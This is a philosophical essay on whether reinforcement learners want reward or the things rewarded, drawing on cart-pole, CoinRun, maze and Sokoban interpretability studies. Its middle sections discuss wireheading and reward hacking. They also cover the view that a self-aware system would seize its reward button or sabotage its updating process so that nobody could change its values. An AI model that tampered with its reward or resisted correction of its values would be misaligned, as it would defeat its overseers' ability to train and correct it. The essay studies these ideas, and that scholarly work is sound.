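Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, as Pober presents it, requires a representation of the thing wanted, such as sunshine, that contributes to the learning signal. It doesn't require a representation of reward. The part of the system that registers received reward doesn't represent anything, because whatever amount it registers is the amount received, so it cannot be wrong. Tan asks whether the learner can represent things *as rewards*, which is a harder condition to meet and isn't the one in the theory.

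The cart's representation of an upright pole contributes to its learning signal through the critic's value estimates. In the standard equation for the error, r + 0.99 × V(s′) − V(s), the pole's angle affects these estimates, V, but not the reward, r. Suppose the pole is nearly vertical and the critic has learned that such states usually last about 200 more steps. Its estimate will be about 87. If the pole is at eleven degrees and toppling outwards, with three steps left, the estimate will be about 3. The reward is 1 in both states. So if anything in the cart marks the upright pole as better, it is the critic's estimate, which the cart learned from the way earlier attempts ended. That estimate isn't a measure of uprightness, though, because a perfectly vertical pole gets a low estimate when the cart is about to run off the end of its track.

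On a literal reading of Schroeder's theory, this indirect contribution counts, because V(s′) has a plus sign in the equation just as r does, and so the cart wants its pole upright. But the same reading implies that a monkey trained to expect juice after a light wants the light for its own sake. A reward theorist can avoid this by counting only contributions made through received reward, but that also rules out the upright pole, which, like the light, predicts reward without being the reward.

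Pober's revised theory ties desire to predicted reward, but it doesn't help here. On his theory the monkey wants the juice that the light predicts. By the same reasoning the cart would want whatever its upright pole predicts, which could be further 1s or further time before the attempt ends. Tan takes the value estimates to represent average reward, but on this task more reward always comes with more time, and Shea accepts that the content of some simple systems' representations is indeterminate between such options. Pober also allows that a cue can come to be wanted for its own sake, but that would need a separate explanation. So neither theory supports a good argument that the cart wants the pole to stay up, which is what an onlooker would most naturally say it wants.

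### What a prediction error represents

The error is more plausibly a representation than r is. Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that such signals represent other representations. This is surprising because people usually regard meta-representation as sophisticated. Researchers have substantial evidence of it in dolphins and some primates, and dispute whether any other animals have it. But the case for finding it in a simple learner is straightforward. In the actor-critic framework, as *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes it, the learner has only one estimate of the reward to expect from a behaviour, and the error indicates that this estimate is inaccurate.

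On this view, which Tan accepts, the error has two kinds of content. Its sign indicates whether the estimate was too low or too high, and that indication can be true or false. Its size is more like an instruction to change the estimate by a certain amount.

Tan considers a rival view, on which the error is about the gap between the reward and the true average reward for that action. Suppose a slot machine pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the true average is 5. Tan objects that single payments are bound to differ from the average, so this gap is no reason to revise an accurate estimate. But if the learner's estimate is exactly 5, the gap between the payment and the estimate is also 5 every time, and the learner still revises its estimate, so the objection applies equally to Tan's own view. A simpler reason to prefer Tan's view is that the learner calculates the error from its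 estimate and has no access to the true average. We can then say that when the machine pays 10, the error falsely indicates that the estimate was too low, and that such mistakes tend to cancel out over many pulls.

If Shea is right, the cart represents its own mistakes as well as the angle of its pole. But those mistakes are about future reward, so representing them doesn't amount to treating the pole as a reward.

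### Where the simpler equation makes a difference

Tan writes the error as r − V, which leaves out the value of the next state. With a reward of 1 at every step, a learner that used this equation would never learn to balance the pole. Every estimate would rise to 1 and the errors would fall to zero, so a push that kept the pole up would have the same estimate as one that led to its fall.

The equation makes sense in Tan's account because the reward there is different. After each push, the critic receives a new description of the cart and pole and turns it into a number that reflects whether the pole is now more or less upright. A learner with that reward could need much less foresight, and its r would carry information about the pole. So Tan's argument fits Tan's machine better than the standard one. The two machines also choose differently, because Tan's actor favours the push with the higher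 estimate from the critic, whereas the standard actor has its own policy.

Anyone can meet the objection from the constant reward of 1 by rewriting the cart's reward function so that it gives more reward the closer the pole is to upright. The upright pole would then be directly rewarded, but it would still matter how the learner gets that reward.

### Whose reward is it?

The designers' choice of reward function does not show that the cart's "wants" are really theirs, since no animal chose to find sugar rewarding either. In Shea's example, a person learns which key to press because it earns money. We can explain the pressing by saying that money reinforces it, and why money does so is a further question. The designers' code gives out a 1, but the learner's updating rule makes the 1 something to pursue. If the sign of r in that rule were reversed, the same 1s would train the cart to drop its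 pole as fast as it could.

A more serious difficulty is that the learner's own representations play no part in producing its reward. In Pober's description of animals, the reward system calculates reward from the animal's representations of its surroundings and body. A rat gets the reward of sweetness from saccharin, which contains no sugar, because its reward system responds to the taste. In the usual cart program, the reward code reads the pole's true position from the simulation and passes the learner a finished number. Suppose that the cart has the rewritten reward function, and that a fault makes the angle reading that reaches the learner stick at zero. As the pole falls, the learner still represents it as upright, but its reward drops. On Schroeder's theory, the cart can want its pole upright only if its representation of the pole helps produce the reward.

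One could reply that the reward code is part of the system. The system then reads the pole's angle and turns it into a reward, and the code does the job that brain circuits do for the rat. This reply has some force, because whether a machine wants something shouldn't depend on which file a line of code is in. But the case for wanting then depends on a boundary that nobody had a strong reason to draw in one place rather than the other. A robot that judged the pole's angle with its own camera and computed its reward from that judgement would leave less room for argument.

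Some philosophers would reject the idea that the reward signal makes anything a reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes treating reward signals as information about "basic value", a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. One slide describes Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain Kurt's psychology completely even if nothing is holy. On this proposal, the designers' 1 would be evidence of value, which the learner might weigh or distrust. The cart does neither, and it has no further quantity for the 1 to be evidence of, so the proposal suits a more complicated learner.

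### When the learning stops

Freezing the cart's weights affects its representations and its rewards differently. The frozen actor still represents the angle of its pole, because functions in Shea's theory depend on a system's history. Shea even allows that a system can keep a function it can no longer perform. But whether the pole, or anything else, is a reward to the cart depends on how the learning signal arises. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the standing desire would have to be the route by which representing something adds received reward to the error. On Pober's, it would have to be the learned link, stored in the critic's weights, between a cue and the reward it predicts. Engineers remove both the route and the link when they delete the critic.

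Suppose instead that they lock all the weights but leave the critic running. Its estimates still rise and fall with the pole, and the program still computes an error after every push, but the errors no longer change the weights. The link between cue and prediction is intact, so it could still be the desire on Pober's theory. But he defines the standing state partly by its role in producing a learning signal, and it is unclear whether an error that cannot lead to learning is such a signal. Tan identifies reward with the creation of the signal and says that learning may or may not follow, which suggests that the error qualifies. But Tan also says that it is a learning signal only because it has the potential to produce learned behaviour. A person under anaesthetic keeps their desires because the relevant wiring is still there. A cart whose learning someone could switch back on with one setting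 seems comparable, but a cart with no critic does not.

A critic will say that the reward theory focuses on something irrelevant, because the cart balances its pole equally well in all these conditions. A reward theorist can reply that the frozen actor's behaviour is something like habit. Tan describes Phong, who tends to leave the refrigerator door open when he is hungry and is later annoyed that the milk has gone off. Phong never wanted the door open, even though he has a stable disposition to leave it that way.

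The reply is consistent, but it points to a difference between the cart and a person. Tan notes that severe Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine-releasing neurons, can leave people completely paralysed and unable to get moving again by reflecting on what it would be best to do. Schroeder's case for identifying desire with the reward system rests partly on facts like this, because they suggest that the system helps produce action as well as train it. The standard cart's critic only trains the actor. A learner that chooses by comparing value estimates, as Tan's does, is more like a person in this respect, because it couldn't choose a push without those estimates.

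### Two numbers in a table

A much simpler machine shows how little is needed for Tan's argument to apply. It has two buttons and a table with one number for each, both starting at 0.5. It usually presses the button with the higher number and occasionally presses the other. After each press, it moves that button's number a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button always gives 0. After one press of each, the numbers are 0.55 and 0.45. After twenty presses of the left button, its number is about 0.94.

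Tan's equation, r − V, describes this machine exactly. The payment comes first in the subtraction, so the argument from the minus sign applies unchanged. Here r also carries information, since a 1 indicates that the button has paid. Shea's other conditions might not exclude the machine either. If someone swapped the buttons' payments, the machine would eventually switch buttons, and it uses its two numbers because they correlate with what the buttons pay. So if Tan's argument works for the cart, it probably also works for two numbers and a subtraction, which a child could do with pencil and paper. The reward theory excludes thermostats because they never learn. But few people who doubt that a thermostat wants a warm room will be more willing to believe that a table of two numbers wants to be paid.

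Tan would presumably accept the result, since he closes the thesis by inviting readers to question the intuitions behind other theories of desire. Shea similarly says that marginal systems really do represent things, but that saying so explains less about them than about richer systems. This is easier to accept for representation than for desire, because people don't usually think that anything important follows from a system representing an angle.

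Intuitions about simple machines could well be wrong, but a theory that overrides them should explain something we couldn't explain without it. In animals, the learning signal helps to explain perception as well as action and pleasure. In an experiment Tan cites, Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated the brain region that releases dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked its dopamine receptors. In the button machine, the signal changes two numbers, which only determine which button the machine presses next. We can explain this by saying that the machine has learned which button gives reward, and saying that it wants the reward adds nothing to the explanation.

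The reward theory already requires that a system represent the thing it wants and that this representation help produce the reward. A reward theorist could exclude the button machine by insisting on this requirement. The standard cart also fails it, or passes only with generous assumptions about where the system ends. But a robot that recognises an upright pole through its own camera, rewards itself for it and goes on learning would pass, and an undergraduate could build one. Anyone who finds it absurd that this robot wants its pole to stay up must reject the reward theory or add another condition, such as feeling or a wider range of effects.

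## Does such a system want the reward itself, or the things that were rewarded?

According to the reward theory, a robot that rewards itself for an upright pole can want the pole to stay up. Someone watching its training could just as easily conclude that it wants the reward, or something else its camera usually showed when the reward came. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what the robot would do if it could get only one of these things, and we may not be able to learn that from its training.

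A robot is trained to water a plant in a corridor. During training the plant always stands at the east end, under a window, and a sensor in the pot sends the robot a reward of 1 whenever dry soil becomes wet. The robot learns to go east and pour. It may want a watered plant, as its designers did, but it may instead want the 1 from the sensor, or to pour water under the window. All three wants lead to the same behaviour in training and earn the same rewards, so the rewards alone can't favour one of them.

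Suppose a robot has been rewarded for watering a plant under the window at the east end of a corridor. The reward is a 1, which a sensor sends when the soil is wet. If somebody moves the plant to the west end, a robot that wants to pour under the window still goes east and wets the floor. A robot that wants a watered plant goes west, and so does a robot that wants the 1, because only wet soil produces it. Now suppose there is also a loose wire in the corridor, and touching it makes the sensor send a 1. The robot that wants the 1 touches the wire and lets the plant die, while the robot that wants a watered plant leaves the wire alone and keeps watering even if the sensor breaks.

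The sensor in this example responds to exactly what the designers care about, but real reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help bring it about, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The chess program rewarded for capturing pieces is an extreme case, since capturing pieces is only a means to winning.

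### Goals as numbers

Many computer scientists describe every goal in terms of reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the system receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, to keep a kitchen clean, a robot would have to recognise dirty plates and remember where they go, so a reward for cleanliness might be enough to produce perception and memory.

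Neither proposal implies that the trained system wants reward. Silver and colleagues make a claim about the abilities that maximising reward would produce, whatever the system wanted. Sutton's hypothesis is about how to express a goal, which may belong to someone other than the system. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the case where the learner has the goal from the case where a designer has it and wants the learner to pursue it.

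Bowling and colleagues also worked out what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. It must compare every pair of options, and it must not go in circles. Mixing two options with the same chance of some other option must not change their order. For any option that falls between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good. The last condition concerns time. Together with the others, it means that the worth of a history breaks up into the reward for its opening step and the discounted worth of the rest:

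u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r is the reward, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The cart's total has this form, with a discount of 0.99 at every step.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that a goal must meet all five conditions to be written as a reward function, and that some reasonable goals don't. A goal may involve things that nobody can compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Ranking these as equal is different from declining to rank them, because a slightly better breakfast would break a tie but might not make the two options comparable.

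Attitudes to risk are also hard to represent with a single reward. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. In each choice, the two options can be matched so that they give the same result in 89 per cent of cases. The other 11 per cent differ in the same way in both choices, so the condition about mixing requires people to take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern of preferences in 1953, and maximising the average of a single reward cannot reproduce it. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, discusses one alternative, which is to give a system several rewards and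 keep them separate.

Even an ordinary goal can be impossible to express if the reward depends only on the latest step. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, and we want it to turn the same way in both but don't mind which way. In the second room, turning left must earn more than turning right if the robot turned left in the first, and less if it turned right. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't meet both conditions, but one that took account of the earlier turn could. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate a general proof from 2021 that rewards of this kind, based only on the latest step, can't express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

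Abel and Ho also argue that reward numbers have meaning only through the preferences they represent, since multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change how policies rank. On this view, it would be odd for the watering robot to want its 1, just as it would be odd for a thirsty person to want the word "water". But the 1 is also a physical signal that changes the robot's weights, and a robot could in principle want that signal as it could want anything else.

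### Shaping and aiming

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training by reward doesn't generally produce systems that want the reward signal. He calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses the reward over doing the task when it can't have both, as a robot does if it touches the wire instead of watering the plant.

In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the parts of the robot that have just been active, which are the ones that recognise rubbish and move the arm. If no part of the robot was concerned with reward, training could not have strengthened such a concern. The robot may later learn what the button does, but this gives it no reason to seize the button. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing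 the button would train it to press the button instead of clearing rubbish.

Training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such systems need not seek it. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red objects if the goal is the only red object around. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that aim at it. Certain learners provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, which for the watering robot might include touching the wire, but the proofs don't apply to a learner that never touches the wire. Turner points out that people's learning, similarly, doesn't force them to travel across the world for a drug they have never taken, however rewarding it would be.

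For simple learners this seems right. The cart's actor takes in four numbers, and the reward isn't one of them, so nothing in the actor could refer to reward, as a wish for reward would have to. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free learners that adjust their policies directly, as the cart's actor does. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an internet forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed, holding that reward is the target of a broad range of algorithms. Gwern's view sounds more plausible for the machine with two buttons, which chooses by comparing estimates of reward. If a third button tampered with the counter and sent a reward of 10, the machine would come to prefer that button after pressing it once.

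Turner also describes how a system might come to want reward. If someone eating pizza thinks about how rewarding it is, the reward strengthens that thought, and over time she may come to eat for the sake of the reward. Whether a system comes to want reward therefore depends largely on whether it has thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A system that modelled its own training could have such thoughts.

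### A learner that knows about its reward

Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers a learner that builds a model of the world, which may include itself, and chooses plans by how much reward it predicts they will bring. He argues that, despite choosing plans this way, such a learner generally doesn't aim at reward.

He pictures the learner as an agent with desires and a "demon" that edits them. If the agent desires an outcome at 10 points and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent had in mind at the time. The demon is just the updating rule and has no understanding. The agent moves a chair to avoid stubbing its toe, and its plan need not include the reward signal.

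Once the agent's model of the world includes the reward signal, though, the agent could come to desire the signal itself. Researchers call tampering with one's own reward *wireheading*. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong drive, which is wanting nothing else. He thinks the weak drive is more likely, but gives two reasons why even that might not develop. The learning process may assign credit mainly to whatever comes shortly before an unexpected reward, and the signal comes too late for that. Desires that form early also tend to prevent others from forming. Once a child fully expects the reward that sweets bring, eating them produces no prediction error. If she learns years later that a certain signal in her brain predicts the same reward, there is no error left to make her desire the signal.

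That last argument requires something ordinary, like sweets, that reliably predicts the reward. If a system learns thousands of unrelated tasks, its rewarded moments may have little in common except the reward. Turner grants that solving mazes and writing sonnets might together strengthen thinking about reward, but notes that the same training selects equally for doing the tasks. When instructions are vague, a system might also do better by working out what its trainers would score highly. Its thoughts about scoring would then come before the reward, and training would strengthen them in the way Turner describes. Turner and Byrnes both accept that a system could come to aim at reward in this way. They doubt that reward would become its main aim, but neither tests this.

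Even tampering wouldn't prove that a system wanted reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that a machine would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the machine's values. Byrnes expects, for the same reason, that a self-aware learner would by default sabotage its demon. Such a system would want control of its reward only as a means, just as Bob wants to walk to the shop only because he wants beer. Its next action might reveal the difference, since a system that wanted reward would send itself some. It is similarly unclear why language models engage in *reward hacking*, in which they score well by exploiting a flaw in how reward is assigned.

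### Coins and cheese

Experiments with games have tested whether systems pursue what earned them reward or something that merely accompanied it. The first, reported by Langosco, Koch and colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. An actor-critic learner took the screen image as input and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained system still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

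This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system in a new situation competently pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin as its example and distinguishes such cases from those in which people give a system the wrong goal. The reward function in CoinRun was correct, which is a problem for the philosopher Chandra Sripada's assumption that competent action follows the reward function.

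The coin did have some influence, since the system missed it less often than a system that couldn't see it would have. The system became much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the system to pursue coins anywhere.

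It is less clear what the system was pursuing instead of the coin, because each level ends at a wall that is also the furthest point to the right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall passable. The system reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But its critic's estimates were highest when the system was just short of the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

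What this machine wants depends on the theory of desire. On the simple action theory, it wants to go right, because it is disposed to. On Pober's theory, it seems to want to be at the wall, where its critic's estimates are highest. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the best candidate is the coin, the source of all its reward. But the game's code produced that reward without using the machine's own representations, so on a strict reading of their theory the machine may want nothing.

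In another of these games, the learner received reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it held. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although in training they had been a means to reward.

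The best-studied case is a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it then went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a version trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, this mouse reached the cheese about 71 per cent of the time, so it did not simply want the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes diverged, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese.

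Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that, about halfway through, 11 of the 128 grids of numbers tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the numbers in these grids with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the parting changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. Raising just one of 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to a spot with no cheese. By Shea's standard, this is good evidence that the network represents the cheese and uses that representation, and no one has shown as much for a representation of reward.

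Later experiments show why such errors survive training. Suppose scores on each level run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, and training that stops slightly short of perfection may never correct it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a general version of this and tested it. Under ordinary training, their mouse kept seeking the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of levels. They also tried training that favours levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the system's own. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on many more levels of that kind. This method worked even when such levels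 made up only 1 per cent of the original set. But in the game with keys and chests, one version of it did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked what systems pursue when training does not determine this. They trained 108 systems to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, most of them on two different objects in turn. They then tested each system on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. The systems' choices were mostly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object a system would reach more often for 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second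 stage did not reward. Two systems that finish training on the same reward function can therefore pursue different things.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes. But in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So even when we know every feature that accompanied the reward, we can't easily predict which one a system will pursue.

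### What "reward-maximising" can mean

The phrase can describe a system's training, in which an updating rule changed the weights in ways that tended to increase reward. This is true of the cart and the CoinRun system, and it remains true of their past after engineers freeze the weights. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes goals as measures of success from goals as target states. Reward is a goal in the first sense, which doesn't imply that any of the system's target states involve reward.

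"Reward-maximising" can also describe behaviour. The CoinRun system gets plenty of reward when the coin is at the end of the level and little when it isn't. It always maximises some reward function, such as one that rewards going right, but this tells us little because the same is true of any fixed policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that we can define a reward of +1 for whatever action the policy takes in each situation and −1 for any other. By that standard, a thermostat maximises reward. Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares how probable a path is for something pursuing a goal and for something following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed. It gave about 0.07 for the path of a system that had memorised one route and got stuck.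 An interpretationist could count the high score as evidence of a desire, but the desire would be for the old location and not for reward.

Finally, "reward-maximising" can describe a system's aim, and a system wants reward only if it is reward-maximising in this sense. Neither its training nor its score establishes that it has this aim. The games can't settle the question either, because they gave the systems no way to trigger their reward directly and no representation of it. The reward theory doesn't imply that the system wants reward, because it holds that what we desire is the thing rewarded. A reward theorist can therefore accept Turner's view that reward shapes a system without becoming its aim. But the CoinRun system learned from a reward for coins and ran past them, so the theorist can't find out what a machine wants by reading its reward function.

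## Can a reward learner act for reasons?

Even if the CoinRun system wanted to be at the wall, we couldn't yet say that it ran right *in order to* get there. A want explains an action only together with some view of what the action will bring about. Bob walks to the shop because he wants beer and thinks the shop sells it. If he thought the shop was shut, he would want beer just as much but stay at home. Petersson describes the usual picture, in which desires set an agent's goals and beliefs have a subordinate role.

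The view can be very modest. In an example from *A biologically plausible embodied model of action discovery*, it is the prediction that pressing a certain switch will turn on the light in the corner. Someone who wanted the light on and happened to lean against the switch would get what they wanted, but wouldn't have acted to get it.

To *act for a reason* is, roughly, to do something because of a fact that counts in favour of doing it. Bob's reason for going to the shop, for example, is that it sells beer. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that many reward learners are agents in a basic sense and that some of them act for reasons.

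### Learning to use one's own effects

Fred Dretske held that actions are behaviour governed by thought, but he required very little for something to count as a thought. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Its pecking is now an action by Dretske's criteria, because the inner state correlates with something in the bird's surroundings and the bird learned to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation.

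Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that these criteria are too broad. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which the system receives the correct answer after each guess and adjusts towards it. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and AlexNet learned to answer "panda" partly because of that correlation. So it meets Dretske's criteria, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but isn't an agent.

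DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement, also meets the criteria, but it learned from the pixels on the screen and the score, without being told the correct move. Its moves also changed what it saw next. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a screen where high scores are possible, so DQN had to learn to use the effects of its moves on later screens. AlexNet could not learn this, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

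Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to *instrumental value*. The process must use information about which outputs lead to which inputs, and must work to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. This is an account of *minimal agency*, the least a system needs to count as an agent.

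The cart qualifies as an agent because its prediction errors pass credit back from later states to the pushes that led to them. The machine with two buttons doesn't, because pressing a button doesn't affect the choice it faces next. Tan's argument seemed to imply that this machine wants something, so if both accounts are right, it would have a want without being an agent.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also separate reinforcement learners from other machines, but for a different reason. Following Gilbert Ryle, they contrast abilities, which agents acquire through practice and feedback, with dispositions such as the fragility of glass. They argue that reinforcement learners have abilities and that systems built from logical rules have only dispositions. Butlin's condition about later inputs excludes AlexNet, but a test of practice and feedback alone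 would not, because AlexNet also improved through many corrected attempts.

Butlin's account makes agency depend on a system's past. Suppose engineers record what the trained cart does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second controller to copy it. The two controllers push identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because only its training was sensitive to where the pushes led. He also holds that a system remains an agent after engineers freeze it. If the reward theory of desire is also right, the frozen cart is an agent but has no desires.

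That is consistent, because by a "goal" Butlin means a standard of success that comes from a system's training, and he says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind. But it is odd that two controllers that will behave identically from then on should differ in whether they act. Butlin replies that accounts based on reasoning at the moment of choice have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning of that kind.

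### One choice, made twice

Some learners reason at the moment of choice by using a model of their environment to search ahead. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that these learners are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

A robot stands in a hall. The left door leads to the kitchen, where collecting a cup of coffee earns a reward of 10. The right door leads to the study, where collecting a newspaper earns 6. Going through a door earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step.

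A model-free robot stores a number for each action in each room and corrects it by a fraction of the prediction error, as the cart's critic does. It estimates the value of the room it enters next as the highest number stored for that room.

All the stored values start at 0, so going through the left door for the first time doesn't change that door's value. The robot then collects the coffee, and if the fraction is a half, the stored value of collecting coffee rises from 0 to 5. On the next trip, the error at the left door is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the door's value rises to 2.25. After many trips through both doors, the left door's value settles at 9 and the right door's at 5.4. The robot goes left because 9 is greater than 5.4, a comparison that doesn't involve coffee.

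A model-based robot keeps one table of where each door leads and another of what it can earn in each room. In the hall, it works out that the left door leads to the kitchen, where coffee earns 10, so going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. So it also goes left, and someone watching both robots could not tell them apart.

Now the household gives up coffee, and collecting it earns 0. Someone carries each robot straight to the kitchen ten times, lets it collect the worthless coffee, and then puts it back in the hall. The model-free robot's value for collecting coffee has fallen almost to 0, but its value for the left door is still 9, because it hasn't used the door since the change. It therefore goes left, and only then registers an error of about −9, which lowers the door's value to about 4.5. The next time, it goes right. The model-based robot calculates 0 for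 left and 5.4 for right, and goes right immediately.

Psychologists call this test *outcome devaluation* and use it on animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made some of them ill after they ate that food away from the lever. When the lever returned, those rats pressed it less. Pressing no longer produced food, so they could not have learned to press less from getting that food when they pressed. They had apparently been pressing partly to get the food. Rats trained for much longer often keep pressing, which psychologists describe as habit.

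Butlin argues that the model-based robot has the two things that explain what Bob does. It represents the coffee as worth having and the left door as the way to it, and it chooses by combining the two. In a passage quoted in Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Butlin writes that such systems act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". The same facts produced the model-free robot's 9, but that robot cannot separate their contributions to the number when one of them changes.

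Behaviour alone doesn't prove that a system searches ahead, so we have to look inside it to find out how it chooses. A model-free robot that could sense whether the household was drinking coffee could learn separate values for the doors in each case, and it would then switch doors as soon as the household's habit changed. A model-based robot would keep fetching coffee indefinitely if engineers had frozen its tables.

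### Planning that nobody built in

Studies of the internal workings of trained systems have shown that model-free training can itself produce a system that looks ahead. The evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner is stuck, which can make the level impossible.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban without a built-in planner or model of the game. Networks of this design solve more levels when given extra computing time before their first move. This could be a sign of planning, or of complicated habits that look like it.

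The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the network's activity at one square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did much better than probes given only the board. Their predictions across the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes matched the network's later moves more closely when the researchers first made the network stand still for five steps.

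To test whether the network used this plan, Bush and colleagues altered it. They built 200 levels, each with a long route and a short one that the network normally took. They added the pattern of activity that meant "never" at the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the long route's direction at its start. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random patterns of similar size. When they altered the route for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. Changes to the first layer worked less well for boxes, at 56.2 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent with random patterns.

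This is strong evidence that the network has plans and acts on them. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it is mostly examples of the network starting on one route, meeting an obstacle and switching to another.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They found 59 grids of numbers, laid over the board, that hold the planned routes. When they erased what these grids carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The connections between grids extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, following the way a push would move a box. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and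 erase it. The network had therefore learned part of a model of what its pushes do. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already predicted the same network's actions about 50 steps ahead.

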